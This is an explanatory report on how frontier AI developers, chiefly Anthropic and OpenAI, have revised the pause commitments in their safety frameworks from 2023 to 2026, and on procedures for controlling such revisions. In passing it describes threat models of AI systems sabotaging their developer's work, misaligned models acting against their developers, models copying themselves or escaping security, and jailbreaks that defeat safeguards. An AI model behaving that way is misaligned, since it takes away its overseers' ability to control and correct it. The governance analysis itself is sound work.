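# How AI developers' pause commitments are revised, and how revisions can be controlled

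## What a pause commitment is, and why the right to revise it matters

A pause commitment is a developer's published statement that it will stop or delay training or deploying an AI model under stated conditions. The companies that build the most capable models put these statements in longer policies on catastrophic risk, called safety frameworks. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve such frameworks and scored them against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, finding a median score of 18%.

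Each company wrote its own conditions, judges whether a model has met them, and can rewrite them. Their value depends a good deal on the process for rewriting them.

### The parts of a safety framework

The core of a framework is a conditional promise. In the general form given by the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay development or deployment if the safeguards need more time. To carry this out, a developer needs a threshold (the level of capability or risk at which the promise applies), tests that show whether a model has reached it, a list of required safeguards, and a rule for what happens if the safeguards are late. This last rule is the pause commitment. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies share roughly this structure, according to the comparison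 in *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), but the firmness of the wording varies. Most of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read use phrases like "may consider" instead of a firm promise to pause, which commits the developer to very little.

Anthropic (2023) spelled out every part in version 1.0 of its RSP. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it raised the risk of catastrophic misuse substantially above the risk from search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

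Each level has two sets of safeguards, containment measures and deployment measures. Containment measures come first, because a thief could misuse a model that its developer never released. For ASL-3, they mainly require security strong enough that non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and a state could steal them only at significant expense. Deployment measures must be ready before anyone inside or outside the company uses the model. The main one is a test in which world-class experts must try and fail to get the model to help with catastrophic misuse.

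Anthropic then promised to stop scaling, hold back new models, or both, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the relevant level. Scaling here covers any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

A developer cannot easily halt a training run exactly at a threshold, since testing takes time and models come in discrete sizes. Anthropic therefore aimed for its tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. It also committed to test after every fourfold increase. A model that just missed the trigger at one check could be almost four times past that point by the next, which would leave a factor of about 1.5 (6/4)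 before the level that worried Anthropic. The provisional test for autonomy consisted of five tasks, such as planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source language model, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks set off the trigger.

If containment measures were ready, Anthropic would then switch them on and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause and study the model. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed it, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one, update the policy and resume training.

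### Build, stop or edit

Suppose a hypothetical developer has a framework of this kind. In March, halfway through a training run, its model reaches the test threshold for help with biological weapons. The framework allows training to continue only once the weights are secure against criminal groups, and the security team will not finish that work before August. A competitor plans to release a model in June.

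The developer can try to build the safeguard faster by moving engineers off products that earn money and buying equipment at short notice, though some of the work can't be sped up. It can pause training until August, which would leave its chips idle and put the competitor's model on sale for two months before training resumes. Or it can edit the rule, for example by raising the threshold so that this model falls below it, replacing the test with one that is harder to trigger, or redefining "safe from criminal groups" so that the security it already has in March is enough.

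Editing the commitment is by far the cheapest of these options. It takes a few people, a draft and a board meeting, and the training run hardly has to slow down. The risk that the safeguard was meant to reduce remains, but it falls mostly on people outside the company, who have no vote on the change and may not know that the condition for pausing was met. The company may face bad press, angry staff or a regulator's questions, but these would come later, if at all, whereas idle chips cost money from the first day. The executives who propose the edit would probably also be the ones held responsible for a delay.

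None of this shows that any particular developer has acted on the incentive. But a pause commitment constrains a developer only when safeguards are late, as in that March, which is also when the developer has the strongest reasons to revise it.

A developer that can edit its framework at will can still use it for planning. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, argues that writing such a policy forces a developer to identify the dangers it cannot yet handle and decide which safeguards to work on first. Later edits don't remove that benefit, but they can make the document less useful to outsiders, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may serve internal iteration better than external accountability. California's SB-53 now allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation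 of a developer's own framework, so a developer that loosens its framework may also reduce what the state can enforce against it.

### Why the text cannot stay fixed

Forbidding revisions would not work either. Anthropic compared its 2023 policy to "building the airplane while flying it", because nobody had yet built the systems that the higher safety levels were meant to cover. Anthropic left AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model, so the policy required at least one revision from the start.

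Tests also become outdated. Anthropic described its five autonomy tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change. One depended on the company's API as it then existed, and another on a particular open-source model of the time. Anthropic planned to replace any task that had appeared in the training data with a new one of similar difficulty, because a model might pass the original from memory. Leaving the text unchanged can even weaken a framework in practice, because a test designed for the models of 2023 and the methods then available for drawing out their abilities may miss what a later model can do.

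The baseline for judging risk also changes. Anthropic measured misuse risk against a world without advanced AI, so it allowed that a model might return from ASL-3 safeguards to ASL-2 if defences improved or the dangerous information became widely available. It specified in advance that information available from other companies' language models would not count, because otherwise each developer could cite another's models to justify weaker safeguards, and all of them could lower their standards together.

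In practice, revisions have been frequent. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the RSP, from 1.0 to 3.4, five of them from 2026.

A justified revision and a convenient one can happen at the same moment and look the same from outside. Under the branch of Anthropic's 2023 procedure for a test that proves too cautious, the test trips, training pauses, staff decide that the alarm was false, the company writes a new test and training resumes. This may be right, since Anthropic wanted its tests to trip early, but a company that simply wished to carry on would produce the same public sequence. However rigid a framework should be, outsiders need more than the wording of the new rule to tell these cases apart.

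### What ARC Evals and the Seoul signatories settled

ARC Evals (now METR) had advised Anthropic on the RSP, and a week after the RSP's release it published its own list of what a good policy needs. The five components are limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Under accountability, which covers revision, the developer should ensure that it carries out its commitments as intended, that key stakeholders can verify this, that third parties have a chance to criticise, and that changes to the policy itself don't happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

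A change can be rushed without being opaque. The developer in the example could post its new threshold with full reasons on the morning that training resumes, and nobody would have time to object before the change took effect. When a change is opaque, people have nothing definite to object to, however much notice they get.

METR suggested that developers write in an exception for cases where rivals' scaling poses unacceptable risks and other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation, have been exhausted. A developer that used the exception would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was doing so, and that its scaling was no longer safe. This is much harder to announce than a higher threshold, because the developer has to admit that it is exceeding its threshold, whereas if it raised the threshold it could report full compliance.

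Anthropic's own procedure in 2023 met part of this standard. The board had to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body designed to be financially disinterested that elects part of the board. Updates had to appear in the document before Anthropic implemented them. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards a global catastrophe, Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments and making its case public as far as possible. The procedure set no minimum time between publishing an update and implementing it, so Anthropic could publish a change only an hour before making it. It also did not require Anthropic to publish reasons for an ordinary update.

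In May 2024 much of the industry made similar promises. At the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute later put the number at 20. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

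Signatories to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the AGORA archive of AI governance documents, agree to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They should explain how they chose the thresholds, take input from trusted actors such as their home governments, and make it possible to assess whether a model has breached them. If a model meets or exceeds a threshold, they will develop and deploy it further only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

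That is a clear pause commitment, and stronger than many of the frameworks that followed. But the companies choose the thresholds and judge the remaining risk. The preamble also allows their approaches to evolve under all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise not to develop or deploy. Signatories must publicly explain any change and give reasons, but they did not agree to a notice period or outside approval. They have been inconsistent even in giving reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without clear justification, while Anthropic argued its case at length when it removed its unilateral pause commitments in RSP version 3.0.

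### The parts of a revision procedure

A revision procedure makes the rule harder to change without forbidding changes, and it has five parts. The first is classification. The developer must say whether a change is a weakening, which permits something the earlier text forbade or made conditional, or a clarification, which changes the wording but not what is permitted. The second is a record of every past version, with a changelog that gives reasons and a redline, which is a copy of the new text with each insertion and deletion marked. The third is notice, the time between publishing a change and its taking effect. Thirty days' notice would have kept the invented developer's run paused well into April. The fourth is approval, which determines who must be told about a change beforehand and who can block it. Many companies are vague about this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index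 Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks of that year sometimes lacked clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits. The fifth is outside checking, in which people with no stake in the training run compare the old text with the new, and both with what the developer does, because a company can also change how it applies a rule without changing the wording.

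## What Anthropic changed, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic revised the RSP four times in the first 889 days and four more times in the next 134. Version 1.0 came out in September 2023, version 2.0 in October 2024, versions 2.1 and 2.2 in the spring of 2025, version 3.0 in February 2026, and versions 3.1 to 3.4 between April and July 2026. As of 13 November 2026, Anthropic listed no later version on its public log.

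The revisions up to version 2.2 mostly replaced fixed tests and numbers with standards that Anthropic's staff have to apply. Version 3.0 then removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Most versions also tightened something, but the pause commitment is now much narrower than it was in 2023.

### Fewer fixed tests (version 2.0, October 2024)

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described version 2.0 as "more flexible and nuanced" and said the company was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

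Under Version 1.0's threshold for autonomous replication, a model that passed half of the five autonomy tasks needed ASL-3 containment measures before training could continue. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts further testing and faster work on safeguards but makes no safeguard compulsory. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) defines the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and states that the company will "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reaches it.

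This weakened the commitment, because Anthropic could now train a model that the old text would have stopped. Anthropic said it had picked the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought capabilities at that level called for ASL-3 safeguards. In the same version, it added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. In 2023, that capability had appeared only among its early guesses about ASL-4.

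Version 2.0 also removed the tests from the policy. In 2023 Anthropic had published the prompts and pass marks for its autonomy tasks, with a budget of about $1,000 per attempt. From version 2.0 on, staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Under version 2.1, staff map the likely threats, run tests, show that they have drawn out the model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and forecast how further training would change the results. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the case is good enough. If it isn't, Anthropic must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This is stricter in one respect than the old procedure, because failing to prove safety has the same effect as a positive test.

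Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or be triggered too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Commenters debated the change under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. One pointed out that a CEO has a huge incentive to deploy, since holding a model back might jeopardise the company. Another replied that version 1.0 had never specified any evaluation in full detail either. The reply is right about misuse, for which Anthropic published no tests in 2023, but less convincing about autonomy, for which it published five, even if it called them placeholders.

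The change probably mattered more for how Anthropic revises its rules than for how it tests its models. Before October 2024, replacing a test was at least arguably a policy change, with board approval and a public record, but afterward it was an ordinary working decision.

### The first-year review

With version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed version 1.0. The company reported four shortfalls and judged that each posed minimal risk.

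- Its most recent evaluations finished three days after the three-month interval had run out. Anthropic said that the extra time let its teams draw out the model's abilities better. The new policy clarified how to measure the interval and lengthened it to six months.
- Staff had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of version 1.0 required an update. The new policy removed the ambiguity.
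- Some tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. Without them a model can look less capable than it is. Anthropic said that it had begun to track such gaps.
- In one domain, nobody had designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that version 1.0 mentioned. The new policy dropped the number and asked for informal forecasts.

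Anthropic thus failed to meet its rules on the interval and the buffer, and then relaxed both. The three-day delay was trivial and would hardly justify doubling the interval by itself. Anthropic argued that a three-month cycle had pushed its teams to test often when they could have tested more thoroughly and improved their methods. That is plausible, but the only evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefited from the change. The drawback is that improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and tools can now accumulate for twice as long before anyone has to check their effect. Anthropic kept the other trigger for testing, a fourfold increase in effective compute.

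Outsiders know about these shortfalls only because Anthropic published them, which counts in its favour. The two lessons it drew were that it had to get better at tracking compliance and that its policies needed more flexibility.

### Changes that Anthropic did not list

The changelog entry for version 2.0 covers what Anthropic called the most notable changes. At least two other changes of some importance do not appear in that entry or in the one for version 2.1.

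In version 2.1, Anthropic did not repeat its promise to keep the company able to afford a pause. The nearest equivalent is a line about setting expectations with internal stakeholders that training might have to stop.

The other concerns competitors. The 2023 policy allowed substantial loosening only in an emergency on the scale of a reckless rogue state, but by version 2.1 a footnote contained a competitor clause. If another frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, on the grounds that it would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. These conditions are demanding, but an ordinary commercial rival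 could meet them, which is much easier to imagine than an emergency involving a rogue state.

### The promise to define the next level (version 2.1, March 2025)

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, and to do the same for each later level, so that it would always know the warning signs for the level above its current one.

In version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, Anthropic replaced this promise with a looser one, to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgrades to a new set of safeguards. Anthropic said the old promise would add unnecessary complexity, because dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in discrete levels. The new thresholds partly support this. Anthropic split its threshold for AI research and development (R&D) in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, covers a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher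 at the company, and requires ASL-3 security despite its number. The upper one, AI R&D-5, covers a dramatic acceleration in the rate of AI progress and requires at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states.

Anthropic still had to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. But this deadline was later than the old one, which required some of the work while models were still one level below the threshold. Anthropic had not yet described the ASL-4 safeguards and said only that it planned to add more about them in a future update.

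The date the old promise ended is less clear. Anthropic announced in the changelog for 2.1 that it had decided "not to maintain" the promise, which suggests that it lasted until then. The entry for 2.0 doesn't list its removal, but that entry also omits the competitor clause and the promise about finances, so the omission is weak evidence that the promise was still in place. Anthropic could have removed it in October 2024 and not recorded the change until five and a half months later. Settling the question requires comparing the full texts.

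Someone who read only the public log would not have learned of the removal. Anthropic summarised version 2.1 there as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise to reconsider its thresholds, but not the old one it replaced.

Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could substantially help the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. This strengthened the policy, since earlier versions had no separate threshold for such help.

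### Insiders (version 2.2, May 2025)

The next revision changed one footnote. It took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

The ASL-3 security standard covers theft of model weights by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's employees. Version 2.1 made one exception among employees, for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) widens the exception to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state has compromised them. It also defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request access for a limited time.

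Version 2.2 excluded a kind of insider that Anthropic's security had to address under version 2.1. An example is an engineer with no foreign backing and no special skill at theft who can request an afternoon's access to those systems and decides to sell the weights.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For the weapons threshold, it said the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft, and said few employees could steal the weights. For the AI R&D-4 threshold, it said the danger is that AI systems inside the company sabotage its work, which doesn't involve theft.

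Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered the standard just before having to meet it. He also doubted that the change was minor, because outsiders could not tell how many employees had the kind of access that now put them out of scope.

Nobody outside the company can settle the second objection, but it identifies the weak part of Anthropic's argument about weapons. A single stolen copy posted online would give everyone a model without safeguards, so the argument holds only if theft by insiders is both unlikely and less likely than a jailbreak. That likelihood depends on the size of the group, which Anthropic described as relatively small without giving a number. Because of the timing, nobody outside the company saw whether Anthropic could have met the old standard, though this doesn't prove that it would have failed.

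### What replaced the unilateral pause (version 3.0, February 2026)

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which is version 2.0, opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens by describing a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks".

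Under the pause rule in force just before the rewrite, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the CEO and the RSO could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If interim measures were impossible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any model that was at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Apart from the competitor clause, none of this depended on what other companies did.

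Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are demanding, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The effect varies by type of risk:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** Anthropic still commits to keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** Version 2.2 had an expectation of ASL-4 safeguards for the nearest equivalent threshold. Anthropic now promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. Security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, roughly level 4 of the five that the RAND Corporation defined for protecting model weights, is a recommendation for the industry.
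- **Automated R&D.** Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic now promises a set of projects, including ambitious research on security and comprehensive logs of its critical development work, and again leaves the level of security itself to the industry recommendations.
- **Radiological and nuclear weapons.** These no longer have a threshold.

Version 3.0 also removed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. This requirement was close to taking effect when it was removed, but nothing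 published shows that the difficulty with the threshold caused the rewrite, and Anthropic chose to publish a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway. Version 3.0 has a new threshold for AI systems that are in a position to carry out sabotage. Anthropic promises to report on this risk and expects to meet the recommended standard, but does not guarantee that it will.

Anthropic's stated reason for the new approach was a collective action problem. It argued that the risk to society depends on all developers together, and that if one pauses while the others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Whether the argument justifies giving up the pause is disputed. It is also an incomplete description of the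 change, because version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards when a reckless competitor made them pointless. Under that version, Anthropic had to pause unless it invoked this exception and publicly admitted the danger. The rewrite changed the default, so that Anthropic now has to delay only if certain conditions hold.

### Appendix A and "Anthropic in the lead"

These conditions are in an appendix on competitors. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the appendix describes three scenarios. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI R&D.

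The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies if Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry, and will delay both development and release until it has one. The commitment lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

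In the second scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and will delay until it can do so.

The third applies when a single competitor has introduced a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

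Neither commitment to delay applies in a close race where Anthropic is not in the lead and at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for the rewrite, so the omission is presumably deliberate. It may also be the most likely situation. The appendix also requires no delay for a model that reaches a threshold for biological weapons but cannot automate AI research, however far ahead Anthropic is. Under these terms, the invented developer whose model reached a biological threshold in March would have had no commitment to delay, and so no need to edit its policy.

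Even in the first scenario, delaying could end the commitment, since a long delay gives competitors time to catch up. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is clear or strong enough, and it warns that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, stating whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic may argue in the report that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already create. If that argument is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report. Under version 2.2, the CEO and the RSO made such decisions and only had to share them with the board and the LTBT. Anthropic must also commission an outside review of any report that covers a highly capable model and contains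 significant redactions.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls ambitious but not hard commitments. It says it will strive not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, but version 3.4 contains no equivalent promise.

### Four revisions in 134 days (versions 3.1 to 3.4)

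The four versions after the rewrite followed at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days.

Version 3.1 (2 April 2026) redefined the threshold for automated AI R&D. Anthropic had written that a model would reach it by compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic said that it meant capabilities. Anthropic also stated explicitly that it can pause whenever it sees fit, which was already true. It wrote on its public log that neither edit significantly changed the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

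This threshold determines which models count as highly capable, and so when Anthropic might have to delay. Anthropic changed the definition again in version 3.4 (8 July 2026). If overall progress is steady or slowing, it will not treat the threshold as crossed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". The problem is hard, as Anthropic says, but it had now changed the threshold twice within five months of the rewrite, and what remains of its pause commitment depends on that threshold.

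Version 3.2 (29 April) strengthened the policy. The LTBT can now require an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get its approval for the choice of reviewers and brief it regularly. But Anthropic still only has to consult the LTBT before the board approves changes to the policy itself.

Version 3.3 (26 May) made the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons stricter in one way and looser in another. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help capable groups make weapons with effects "far beyond" those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new threshold covers more weapons, because they need only have the potential for consequences comparable to COVID-19. But the model must now be able to replace a scarce expert, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of perhaps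 a few hundred leading specialists. A model that saved such a team a year of work without replacing the specialist might have reached the old threshold but would not reach the new one. Anthropic said only that the revision tracks the threat more closely. Version 3.3 also refined the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.

### Smaller changes

The changelog in version 3.4 covers every revision since 2023. The table lists the remaining substantive changes, some of which also loosened a rule.

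| Version | Earlier rule | New rule | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | "ASL" refers to both models and safeguards | "ASL" refers to safeguards only, with separate capability thresholds | Safeguards can target specific capabilities |
| 2.0 | A detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards | An overall standard, with criteria for meeting it | Easier to adapt as understanding improves |
| 2.0 | Expert red-teaming (simulated attacks) before internal or external use of an ASL-3 model | Red-teaming for general access; access controls and monitoring for internal use and trusted users | Safeguards should fit the type of deployment |
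| 2.0 | ASL-2 security covers scaled attacks and distillation (training a copy on a model's outputs) | No such commitment | Models at ASL-2 have not reached harmful thresholds |
| 2.0 | Tests allow for improvements costing up to 1% of the training budget | Tests match the effort expected of likely attackers | Specific methods go out of date |
| 3.4 | All staff with regular clearance receive the unredacted Risk Report | At least 200 employees receive it; other staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted one | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |
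| 3.4 | A Risk Report describes the risks on the day of publication | It describes them on a date up to 30 days earlier | Avoids rushed analysis of recent changes |
| 3.4 | No duty to mark redactions in the public report | Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists | None beyond noting that its previous report already did this |
| 3.4 | Unclear whether several outside reviewers can share the work | They can, if at least one of them sees each part | Clarification |

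## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI changed

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework only once, in April 2025, but that revision changed almost every part of the document. OpenAI's list of the changes omitted several that loosened the framework, including the end of a promise to test fine-tuned models. In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite. By the start of December it had published a good deal about its new practices but apparently no new edition of the framework.

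Google DeepMind revised its framework twice in 2025, covering new kinds of risk and weakening its promise to pause. Meta published its first framework in February 2025. xAI published a draft the same month and a fuller version in August.

### The levels that stopped an OpenAI model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, covered four areas of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in each area, both with and without safeguards. It could deploy a model only if every score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if every such score was high or below.

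For example, a model that could teach someone with an introductory biology course to make a known biological weapon would score high. OpenAI could train the model to refuse such requests or restrict it to trusted customers, and release it once its score with safeguards fell to medium. If a model was on course to score critical, OpenAI had to have safeguards that would lower its score to high by the time it reached that level. Work that made the model safer could continue in the meantime.

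OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, dropped the two lower risk levels and kept only High and Critical. OpenAI said the lower levels had played no part in its decisions. Models rated High need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and models rated Critical also need them during development. OpenAI wrote that if a model reached Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

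Under both the 2023 and 2025 editions, OpenAI could release a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough, so the deployment rule changed less than the new wording suggests. OpenAI made a larger change to how it judges the safeguards. In 2023 it planned to run the same capability tests on the model with and without them. In 2025 it called this approach flawed and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the assessment before the company's leadership decides.

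There is a good reason for OpenAI's change. A model trained to refuse may fail a capability test even though a jailbreak would restore the ability, so a low score can be falsely reassuring. But OpenAI gave up a defined result, a score of medium, for a judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient, and its leadership may accept whatever risk remains. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible but objected that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that safeguards worked, so the framework was not "much of a commitment".

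### Which risks OpenAI still counts

OpenAI now sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI used these criteria to narrow the areas it tracks to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The table compares the critical level in the two editions. This is the level that matters most for a pause during training.

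| Area | Critical in December 2023 | Critical in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | The first condition covers "many hardened real-world critical systems" instead of all software; the second is unchanged |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone create a known one, or automates the full production cycle | The same, without the condition about anyone creating a known threat |
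| Nuclear and radiological weapons | The same conditions as for biological and chemical weapons | No threshold |
| Persuasion | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | No threshold |
| Self-replication | Can survive and copy itself profitably with minimal instruction, or can escape OpenAI's security | No threshold |
| AI research | Does AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a twofold gain in computing efficiency | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

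Only the cybersecurity threshold became clearly easier to reach. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached it. In its summary, the company said Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which fits the 2025 wording. Astra would not necessarily have met the 2023 condition about all software, though it might have met the one about novel attacks.

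Most of the other changes weakened the commitments. OpenAI moved self-replication and nuclear and radiological weapons into new "research categories", where it promises to study the danger but sets no level at which it must stop. For self-replication, its listed response is to make the capability a tracked category. In 2023, OpenAI would have had to stop development if a model could copy itself across the internet and pay for its own operation, but under the 2025 text it would first have to revise the framework, unless the model also crossed one of the remaining thresholds.

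OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle the problem through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Those measures may reduce manipulation, but none requires OpenAI to hold back a model. In 2023, however, OpenAI could not sell a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" until safeguards had lowered its score.

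The 2025 edition is stricter about misaligned models, those that act against their developer's intentions. OpenAI now requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a High-level cybersecurity model internally on a large scale. In 2023, its main commitment was to have dependable evidence that a critical model would not start dangerous tasks on its own initiative. The new edition also covers significant agents deployed only within the company and has a competitor clause.

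### The missing entry on fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. It can remove a model's refusals or teach it a new skill. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test for dangerous capabilities in versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question, in order to measure the worst known case.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that testing should match the access outsiders will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". It no longer promises fine-tuning tests for models whose weights stay inside the company. It still promises to test a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. This shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but not what it could do after further training on, say, specialised laboratory protocols.

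The change is easy to defend if the only attackers are customers typing prompts, because they cannot retrain the model. OpenAI also recognises that letting customers fine-tune a model may require a fresh assessment. The change is harder to defend if the weights could be stolen, because a thief could then fine-tune the model. OpenAI said in 2023 that its scores without safeguards were meant to guide its security efforts, and for that purpose tests of fine-tuned versions matter even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

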